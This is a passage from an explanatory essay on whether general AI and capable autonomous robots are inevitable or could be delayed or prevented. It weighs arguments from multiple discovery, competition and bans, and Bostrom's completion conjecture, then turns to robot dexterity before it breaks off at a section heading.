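# Whether autonomous robots and general AI are inevitable or could be prevented

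## What it means to call robots and general AI inevitable

Whether autonomous robots and general artificial intelligence are inevitable depends on how far people can choose which technologies they build. This question is older than the computer. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines were improving faster than people, as the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) recalls in *On Inevitability*. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams argued that technological progress accelerates by a law as constant as the laws of motion. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) credits the computer scientist Vernor Vinge with the first published claim, in 1983, that a "technological singularity" must come, a point past which machines transform human life beyond recognition. In 2021 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, called the future that technology will bring "unstoppable".

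Many people disagree that autonomous robots and general AI are inevitable, for largely unrelated reasons. Some think machines won't be able to handle the physical world. Others want governments to agree not to build general AI, or expect regulators, voters and rivals to block it without such an agreement. Others would accept very advanced AI as long as nobody gives it robots. Much of the dispute arises because each side uses the same words differently.

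### Robots, general AI and superintelligence

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without a person directing each action. A robot vacuum cleaner is one, but a surgical arm that a surgeon steers from a console is not. By this definition autonomous robots already exist, and some do paid work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. The dispute is about capable robots, meaning robots that could do most of the physical work people do, in places nobody has prepared for them.

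General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Writers differ on which people and which tasks they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Fisher and Severini require human-level ability or better over "a range of different tasks" but don't specify the range. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that whether a system is an AGI depends on a set of tasks, the weight each task gets, the scoring method and a resource budget. On its account, a claim that AGI exists or is inevitable is undefined until someone specifies all four.

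Whether general AI can still be prevented depends partly on how it is defined. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the start of an "AGI era". *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called a later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI. Under a loose enough definition, general AI already exists and it is too late to prevent it, so anyone who still hopes to do so must have a stricter definition in mind.

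Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Their forecasts exclude progress in robotics and legal limits on AI. An argument that superintelligence is near therefore does not by itself show that capable robots are near.

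### Where software AI stands in late 2026

Software agents now do a good deal of AI research work, under human direction. By OpenAI's own estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates differed widely between kinds of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

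METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data over about eleven weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers guessed much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Outsiders cannot properly check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

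AI models lag on tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam writes that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably finish in real work grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. So AI is progressing fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but nobody yet knows how much of that progress carries over to other work.

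### Possible, coming, unstoppable

Someone who calls general AI inevitable usually makes three claims: that people could build it, that they will, and that nobody could stop them. The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, but the reverse does not hold. General AI could be possible and never be built, or it could be built even though people could have prevented it.

A few writers deny that general AI is even possible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The essay takes up two objections. One is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. The other is that benchmark scores are steadily rising. Rising scores do not refute the thesis outright, since a system might pass every test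 people have devised and still lack general ability. But the thesis gets harder to defend as the tests get broader. If the thesis is right, there is no general AI to prevent. Borretti thinks superintelligence is possible, though he wants to prevent it. Engineers can plan and readily backtrack, which evolution cannot, so he finds it reasonable to expect that they will improve on the brain.

Even if general AI is possible, people may never build it. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will certainly transform society from those who think it likely will. They put the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the second group because he made the outcome depend on current trends in technology continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. The distinction matters because even a 90% forecast leaves a one-in-ten chance that the transformation won't happen, and a war or a treaty could prevent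 it.

A person can expect general AI soon without thinking it inevitable, as Mowshowitz does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he takes METR's findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems could be driving their own improvement within a year, but a few lines later he writes, "We could stop the labs." In *Quickly, There's No Time* he says that if "we do nothing to slow down", he would be surprised not to see something close to AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes cannot show that intervention would fail, and many forecasts of general AI rest on this assumption without stating it. Amy, a newcomer to the web forum LessWrong, was convinced that general AI was coming but asked in *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?* why people couldn't simply decide not to build it.

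"Nobody could stop it" can also mean either that no single government or company could, because the others would carry on, or that all of them together could not. Arguments about races between rivals support, at most, the first claim, which could be true even if an agreement between the rivals would work. Borretti rejects inevitability mainly because very few companies can push the frontier of AI forward, which is a point about what those companies could do together.

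An argument that even joint action would fail needs something close to technological determinism, the view that physics and incentives largely fix the course of technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the strong form as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and determines social change. The paper objects that this does not hold across much of human history, because institutions and interests help shape what people build and how they use it. The way a story is told can also make technology seem predetermined. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Altman starts with people learning to melt sand and ends with AI. Starting that far back makes the development of AI look like a natural process and obscures the decisions of particular companies.

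### Forecast and recommendation

The claim that governments will suppress general AI is a forecast, while the claim that they should is a recommendation. An investor may expect regulators to suppress the technology and object to it, while a campaigner may want a ban but expect not to get one. Past cases and present incentives bear on the forecast. The recommendation depends on whether the harms outweigh the benefits and whether suppression could work, since there is no reason to attempt it if it can't.

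Claims of inevitability get their political force from that last dependence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI was unavoidable, and therefore that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. Senator Richard Blumenthal likewise argued that a pause was unfeasible because AI was inevitable. The claim that limits are undesirable needs a separate defence from the claim that they are impossible. A limit that cannot work might still do harm, for example by driving research abroad, but a witness who thinks so has to show that harm, because inevitability alone does not establish it.

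Belief can also change the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that people who think general AI is certain feel pressure to reach it first, and that if it does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of what companies and states will do has to account for how they will respond to forecasts. Forecasts of suppression probably make development less likely, since investors who expect a ban have less reason to fund it.

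### Inevitable by when

Without a date, "inevitable" covers the whole future, and over a long enough time almost anything that can happen will. Borretti shows how this can lead people to draw conclusions about the present from claims about the distant future. Someone argues that we should build superintelligent AI today because humans will probably no longer be the leading intelligence a million years from now. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Borretti points out that the same reasoning would imply that a man who will die someday might as well die now.

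Borretti's remedy is to write "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. His examples are that general AI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, though he rejects both claims. More exactly, a technology is n-inevitable if it is certain, or nearly so, that somebody will build it within n years, whatever any single actor chooses. Whatever is 5-inevitable is also 10-inevitable and 100-inevitable, so the claim gets easier to defend but less useful as n grows. A legislator deciding about data centres this year would learn something from hearing that a technology is 5-inevitable, but almost nothing from hearing that it is 1,000-inevitable.

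A claim with a date can also be proved wrong. Adams predicted in 1909 that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, and it did not. Some scholars make claims only about short periods. The economist Daron Acemoglu, as Fisher and Severini note, deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years. That limit is sensible for an economist, but it leaves him unable to confirm or deny most claims about the middle of the century.

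### Delay, restraint and suppression

People who say that a technology "was stopped" may mean delay, restraint or suppression. Delay means that somebody still builds the technology, but later. Restraint means that those who could develop or deploy it, and would gain from doing so, decide not to. Suppression means that outside force, such as law, obstruction, boycott or sabotage, prevents its development or deployment, whether or not the developers agree.

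Restraint and suppression refer to who acted, whereas delay means only that a technology came later. Either one may do no more than delay a technology, but delay can also be unintended, as when a component proves hard to make or the money runs out. Physical difficulty may hold robots back for decades, but it is neither restraint nor suppression, because a company that is unable to build something isn't restraining itself.

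The same measure can involve both restraint and suppression. If several governments sign a treaty against training AI systems above a certain size, the governments exercise restraint, while a company that wanted to keep training such systems is suppressed. Restraint can also be partial. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limited its model GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, which is a restraint on deployment but not on development.

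Whether general AI is inevitable depends more on how long it could be delayed than on what causes the delay. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030 and an agreement could hold it off until 2045, it is not 5-inevitable, but it may still be 50-inevitable. Those fifteen years would be a success for someone who wants time to make AI safe, but not for someone who thinks people should never build general AI.

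### Four possible outcomes

Because general AI and capable robots are different things, there are four ways matters could stand at any given date.

| Outcome | Who predicts it or seeks it |
|---|---|
| General AI with capable robots | People who hold that both will come whatever anyone decides predict it. |
| General AI without capable robots | People who think the physical world too hard for machines predict it; people who would allow advanced AI but withhold robots seek it. |
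| Capable robots without general AI | Supporters of an agreement against general AI could accept it, since such an agreement need not touch specialised machines. |
| Neither | People who expect regulation, public opposition or rivals to suppress both predict it; opponents of both technologies seek it. |

People who think general AI is impossible belong in one of the bottom two rows, depending on what they expect of robots. The world can also move between rows over time. Someone who predicts general AI without capable robots in 2035 may expect both by 2060, and so would not disagree with someone who says both are inevitable by then.

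The two middle outcomes are possible only if general AI and capable robots can exist without each other, and software may be making that harder. In material that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. The company says it also outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots on a test with a simulated two-arm robot. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and a simulated arm doesn't wear out or break real objects. If the claims are accurate, though, a general AI would provide much of the software needed to control robots, and only hardware, cost or law could still prevent one from leading to the other.

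## The case that they will be built whatever anyone decides

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that nobody can prevent general AI or capable robots. It holds that physics and economic incentives have already fixed the broad course of civilization, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now. The essay compares this process to a stream that people can obstruct but cannot keep from eventually reaching the valley floor. The three writers founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

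Their prediction is about AI agents that do entire jobs without human help. It applies to virtually every job, including physical ones, so it covers capable robots as well as general AI. In Borretti's terms, they claim that full automation is n-inevitable, but they give no date and so no value for n. They concede that bans and regulation can delay a technology, but don't say for how long.

People who think these technologies are inevitable argue that technologies depend on earlier ones, so people can invent them only in certain orders. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do. Societies that never met have arrived at the same technologies, which suggests that culture and choice make little difference. On this view, bans fail when a technology offers a quick, large advantage that nothing else offers. AI that replaces workers offers such an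 advantage, so somebody will build it. The early steps of this argument have better support than the later ones, but they do less to show that such AI is inevitable.

### Inventions that several people made

Nobody could have made a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or lit a house with electricity before anyone could generate it. Luke Drago accepts this in *Technocalvinism*. He too has a commercial stake in the answer, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each work for one person. But he argues that the dependence of one invention on another leaves a lot open. For instance, software that defends computer networks need not come after software that attacks them. People who foresee a danger can build the defence first, a strategy its supporters call differential technological development. His logic is sound, because an invention that depends on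 an earlier one isn't inevitable once the earlier one exists.

Barnett and colleagues support the claim that the technology is inevitable with cases of multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to smelt aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's application as its fifth filing that day and Gray's caveat, a notice that he meant to seek a patent, as its thirty-ninth.

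Such cases are common, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in an article that asked whether inventions are inevitable. The idea is itself a multiple discovery, as the sociologist Merton (1963) noted that historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed it out repeatedly over the previous century and a half. Merton also held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones that need special explanation are those that only one person made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains why this counts against the view that discoveries depend on individual genius. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, yet other scientists made them again, so they cannot have required his particular mind.

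Barnett and colleagues extend the pattern to AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year lag is short, but it is only one case, and they picked it from among the things people did build. Measuring lags only for successful inventions can't show how many possible inventions nobody made.

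Multiple discovery does show that it matters little who invents something. If Hall had given up chemistry, Héroult's process would still have given the world cheap aluminium. Suppose ten teams work independently on a technology, and each has a 30% chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one team quits on principle, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. A single researcher or company that drops out of AI therefore probably changes very little, and Barnett and colleagues have a strong case on this point.

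The calculation multiplies together the teams' chances of failure, which is valid only if those chances are independent. A treaty or a shortage of chips affects every team at once, so the calculation doesn't show that a coordinated refusal must fail. If such a constraint cut each of ten teams' chances of success from 30% to 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall from 97% to about 26%. The famous cases of simultaneous invention, such as Hall and Héroult's aluminium process and Bell and Gray's telephone, don't test this possibility, because the inventors all wanted to succeed and nobody was organising a refusal they could have joined.

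Borretti points out that very few companies can push the frontier of AI forward, so AI has less of this redundancy than aluminium did. With two teams instead of ten, the chance that at least one succeeds in the example is only 51%, though companies with as much money as today's AI developers may each have a far better chance than 30%.

### Civilizations that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features the two societies still shared, including irrigated and terraced farms, cities on rectangular grids, currency, stone monuments, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies facing the problem will find it.

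That list omits some large differences. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but, as Drago points out, didn't use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago doubts that explanation, because people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs instead of having them pull carts. Inventions can also be lost. In the second century BC, Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders went nearly two thousand years without the recipe for Roman concrete.

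A defender can reply that all these things eventually appeared, and that Mexico City is now full of cars. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, since it is compatible with any delay. He adds that spreading an invention is different from inventing it. Wheeled transport came to Mexico with the Spanish, so its presence there now is no evidence that the Aztecs would have developed it.

Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less there than in Europe because casting type for thousands of characters was so laborious, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters. The effects of a technology can therefore depend heavily on where it appears, which counts against the claim that technologies develop in roughly the same way everywhere. But people invented movable type more than once, and it eventually transformed printing across the world,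 so its history doesn't count against the claim that technologies will arrive.

Barnett and colleagues also appeal to evolution. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, independently evolved eyes with a cornea, a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago replies that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight. Neither observation has much bearing on whether people could agree not to build AI, because animals don't choose which traits they evolve.

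Drago's historical objections refute the claim that every society follows the same technological path. They are weaker against the prediction about AI, which doesn't require isolated societies to develop the same technology independently. Researchers in different countries now read each other's papers and copy each other's products, so a technology may need to be invented only once to reach everyone.

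### Why rivals would have to follow

According to Barnett and colleagues, any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more developed account of why competition would have this effect. He published it in 2015, while an academic, in response to a long debate among scholars of technology. Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and others had written about technology almost as though it had a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely and explained them entirely by people's interests and rival ideas of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be. Dafoe thought that the constructivists explained the details well but could not explain large, persistent trends. His examples include the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their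 pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War.

In a February 2025 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Dafoe cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that military and economic competition "forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage. The others then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group, even if nobody wants the result. Farming spread even though, according to evidence Dafoe cites, it left the median person with worse health and welfare and brought inequality and warfare.

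This mechanism works only if groups compete hard enough that those who lag behind suffer for it, and if the technology helps them compete, which the shape of a bicycle frame generally doesn't. Dafoe (2015) accepts that determinists and constructivists can both be right, mainly because they look at different scales. Competition weeds out less effective choices over many groups and long periods, but accidents and personalities may decide a great deal in any one laboratory or decade.

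Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that when states compete more, their leaders are more willing to enact policies that speed the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. Their argument is about adoption, and they stress that states get most of their technology from abroad. It therefore supports Dafoe's claim that rivals copy an existing advantage, but has less bearing on whether rivals could all decline to create one. It also implies that a less hostile world would probably adopt AI more slowly.

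The Amish do without much modern technology despite every incentive to adopt it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, cites them as a society that does not advance, but adds that in a feudal age stronger neighbours would have conquered less efficient societies. The Amish can abstain partly because a powerful state defends them. A country with armed rivals has no such protection, so the Amish example shows only that a group can refuse a technology when it is safe to do so.

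Dafoe's argument, like others about races, does not rule out an agreement between the rivals. The process starts only when one rival gains an advantage, so none falls behind if they all hold back and each can see that the others are doing so.

### When bans fail

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, which the United States nearly ended, and human cloning, which nobody has developed. They explain the nuclear power case by arguing that people can give up a technology only where something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, since they are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional ones, and many states built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues cite failed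 controls on the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption as further examples.

Cloning fits less well, because no other technology does what it would do. Barnett and colleagues respond that clones would take decades to grow up, so a country that cloned people would wait decades, if not centuries, for a meaningful advantage. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation, which they consider too short a time to prove much. Their full claim is that prevention fails when a technology is irreplaceable and its advantages are large and come quickly.

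As Drago notes, this claim is narrower than the one Barnett and colleagues started with. Early in the essay they say that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the prerequisites exist, but by this point they say that only those with decisive advantages are sure to. They also concede more with the cloning example than they suggest. Someone who wants a few decades to make AI safe would be content if governments treated AI as they have treated cloning so far.

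Drago also objects that nobody can test the narrower claim. If people give up a technology, a defender can say that its advantage can't have been decisive, and if they build it, that the advantage must have been. This is a fair complaint about anyone who judges the advantage after seeing the outcome. But someone could instead rate many technologies in advance for how large, quick and irreplaceable their benefits are, and then check which ones people gave up.

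Drago also replies that people can create the substitute. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power before they were competitive, costs fell as production grew, and they now compete on price. Drago wants the same support for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He also favours powerful narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein structures.

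The energy example refutes the claim that nobody can change the order in which technologies develop, but it only weakens the claim that full automation will come. Renewables began to displace fossil fuels after two centuries of industrial coal use, so nobody prevented the older technology. Renewables could also replace fossil fuels because electricity is equally useful whatever generates it, whereas an AI assistant that needs a worker is less obviously a substitute for a machine that needs none.

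### A better-equipped cleaner or a robot

Barnett and colleagues make that last point by comparing two ways to clean rooms. One is to give a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish. The other is to build a humanoid robot that cleans the whole room on its own. The first method needs a person in every room, however good the equipment is. With the second, a manufacturer could make a thousand robots, which could clean a thousand rooms at once without any human cleaners.

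Suppose a cleaner works eight hours a day and takes an hour per room. If better equipment cuts that to fifteen minutes, she can clean 32 rooms a day instead of eight. But a thousand rooms a day still require 32 cleaners, and ten thousand require 313. With autonomous robots, no cleaners are needed however many rooms there are, and the only limit is how many robots people can afford to make and run.

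It doesn't follow that the robot is cheaper. If the cleaner earns w an hour, her equipment costs a an hour, and she needs t hours per room, then each room costs t(w + a). A robot that costs c an hour and takes T hours cleans a room for Tc. The robot is therefore cheaper only when

c < (t/T)(w + a).

A worker who earns $20 an hour, uses equipment that costs $2 an hour and finishes a room in fifteen minutes costs $5.50 per room. A robot that takes an hour per room therefore has to cost less than $5.50 an hour to be cheaper. Better equipment lowers that threshold because it also reduces the worker's cost per room. AI that assists workers could therefore stay competitive for quite a while, as Drago expects, and Barnett and colleagues agree that AI will assist workers at first.

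Their case for the long run is stronger. Engineers can keep reducing the robot's cost and the time it takes to clean a room. The cleaner's wage cannot fall below what she needs to live on, and a person can only clean so fast. Unless the robot's improvements level off too early, it eventually outcompetes the cleaner. This assumes that somebody can build a humanoid robot that cleans an ordinary room reliably, and the example offers no evidence for that.

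There are also arrangements between the two. One person might oversee fifty robots and step in when one gets stuck, which would remove most of the labour but not all of it. Customers may prefer a human for some work, such as childcare, even at a higher price. These possibilities weaken the claim that machines will take over virtually every job, but they would not save most cleaners' jobs. A better objection is that the example only explains why companies would want to build such robots for profit, and governments have banned profitable things before. To show that the robots are inevitable, Barnett and colleagues still need their claims about competition and the failure of bans.

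### Whether delay can last

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes an older and more careful version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular product. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some technology consistent with physical laws and material constraints could provide.

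The conjecture is plausible because a neglected technology may still come within reach eventually. People may arrive at the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. Suppose that building general AI today would take a training run costing a billion dollars, and that the cost halves every year. After ten years it would be about a million dollars, and after twenty about a thousand. An agreement that at first had to cover a few companies would later have to cover universities, and then individuals. A permanent ban would have to keep getting stricter to stay as effective, unless it also slowed the research and chip-making that bring the cost down. This is the strongest reason to think general AI is inevitable eventually, and examples of technologies that arrived late do not weaken it.

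Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would fail to reach it, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though other research continued. Supporters of a permanent ban on general AI hope for the second, which Bostrom gives reasons to doubt but doesn't rule out. The conjecture also assumes that research continues, and a catastrophe could end it.

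Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine when or in what order people obtain capabilities, or whether they use them. Bostrom thinks it is consistent with a replay of history in which the Industrial Revolution happens elsewhere, centuries later, or not at all. So a person could accept the conjecture and still expect a treaty to delay general AI for a hundred years.

*Water Above the Ocean* uses the image of the stream to make a similar point. Much of the world's water isn't in the ocean. Some sits far above it in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The writer also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The writer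 does not want to stop AI in the United States, and expects that delaying self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. But the writer objects that Barnett and colleagues write as if they were powerless over the course of technology while they are working to speed it up.

This reply refutes a conclusion that Barnett and colleagues draw from the prediction, though not the prediction itself. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do so. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett himself guessed that wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. If that happens, people will need some income other than wages. How many of them have one will depend on what governments do beforehand, and more time would help governments prepare.

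### Whether people could change course

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, cast the only vote against firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. One objection to inevitability, based on cases like these, is that nobody can be certain where history is heading if a few people at a few moments can have such large effects.

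The objection refutes unconditional inevitability, since a nuclear war might have ended the research that Bostrom's conjecture presupposes. It offers much less support for the idea that an engineer could prevent general AI by refusing to work on it. Petrov could make the decision himself, but an engineer who refuses leaves it to everyone else who could do the work, as multiple discovery would suggest. Although Dafoe is interested in competition, he also thinks that key individuals matter at pivotal moments, and he joined DeepMind partly to advise its leaders. He advises people who want to shape history to look for places where their actions can have lasting effects, because elsewhere the system counteracts them.

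Drago thinks AI researchers have more power than most, because there are so few of them. He writes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he declined, reportedly added another five hundred million to get him. If only a small group can advance frontier AI, they could slow it considerably by refusing together, though not by resigning one at a time. But that power is probably shrinking as software agents do more of the research.

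Drago thinks the same scarcity explains why Mechanize, which needs to hire people, tells them that automation is inevitable. His title compares the belief to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born, and in Drago's version the doctrine frees engineers from blame. If the founders really thought automation inevitable, he argues, they wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. That doesn't follow, because people can be sure that something will happen and still want it sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say they want the medical cures that they expect automation to bring. Their interest in recruiting doesn't make their argument wrong either, though it is a reason to check what they left out.

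They mostly left out coordination. Their examples come from a world of competing states, firms and inventors, and from these they infer that humanity cannot choose its technologies. But people's ability to act together can change. Better ways to negotiate and to check that others are keeping their promises, some perhaps using AI, might let humanity make decisions it cannot make now.

This reply succeeds logically, because Barnett and colleagues show that individual refusals achieve little and that people tend to get around uncoordinated bans, but don't separately argue that a well-coordinated refusal would fail. The reply is much weaker as a forecast. Nobody has shown that such coordination is coming, and it might take a century or more to develop, whereas many forecasters expect general AI within decades or sooner. People who hope for better coordination would probably have to delay AI first,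 which Barnett and colleagues accept is possible.

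## The case that the physical world will hold AI back

Even without a treaty or a ban, it may be a long time before machines do most physical work, because capable robots are hard to build. Robots have poor hands, have little data to learn from and break down often, and mines and factories depend on know-how that nobody has written down. Someone who holds this view can expect general AI within a few years and still expect people to be repairing pipes decades later.

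### What a small child can do

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. Roboticists now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. We see and move without effort, so we don't notice how complicated it is. The Arizona Daily Star quoted Rodney Brooks, an emeritus MIT professor who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, as saying that children of three or four can get around a cluttered house without damaging it, and that by four they can open doors with handles they have never seen before.

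The paradox explains why progress in software is a poor guide to progress in robots, but it doesn't show that robots will stay clumsy. Recognising faces and transcribing speech also come easily to people and were hard for computers for decades, but computers now do both well. We also can't infer how long engineers will take from how long evolution took, because engineers can plan and backtrack, as Borretti says about building better brains.

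### Hands and touch

Companies such as Figure and Tesla want humanoid robots to take over human jobs in workplaces as they are, which requires hands about as good as ours. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argued that these companies' methods won't produce such hands. He has a stake in the question because he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take most jobs soon have asked him why he bothers.

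The history of robot hands supports Brooks so far. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT. More than sixty years later, most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, and suction cups are the other common type. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none is strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Figure and Tesla hope that learning will succeed where six decades of engineering have not. They record video of people doing chores and train a neural network to imitate the movements. Brooks objects that video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips,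 she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text, but Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that suited learning. For speech, they cut the sound into overlapping slices about 25 milliseconds long and split each slice into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone networks. For images, they built networks that recognise a pattern wherever it appears in the picture, an idea taken from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For text, they split words into common fragments and gave each fragment a position in a space where related fragments lie close together. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity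 is more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the problem "a few-years-away" in March of that year.

Johansson's demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman lit the match in roughly 28 seconds, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. A robot four times slower than a person can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough and works all night. When a reader made a similar point, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, because current approaches won't learn the tasks at all. The demonstration doesn't establish that stronger claim. Brooks also accepts that other sensors might do the job of skin, and says he is criticizing training on ordinary cameras alone. His argument therefore counts against one training method, which a company could change. Pulkit Agrawal's group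 at MIT already collects touch data from a robot hand that a person controls through a glove.

Language models should also make people cautious about saying what learning requires. Brooks himself recalls that nearly everyone expected a machine to need some experience of the world before it could handle language well, and that they were wrong.

Brooks's essay pointed readers to a humanoid Olympics that his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, had proposed. It has fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Three months later the robotics company Physical Intelligence said in a post called *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that its latest model, after extra training, had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. This is a company's account of its own product, and extra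 training on particular tasks is different from the general dexterity Brooks had in mind. Still, it is quick progress on the kind of tasks he chose as examples of what robots couldn't do.

### From pictures to movements

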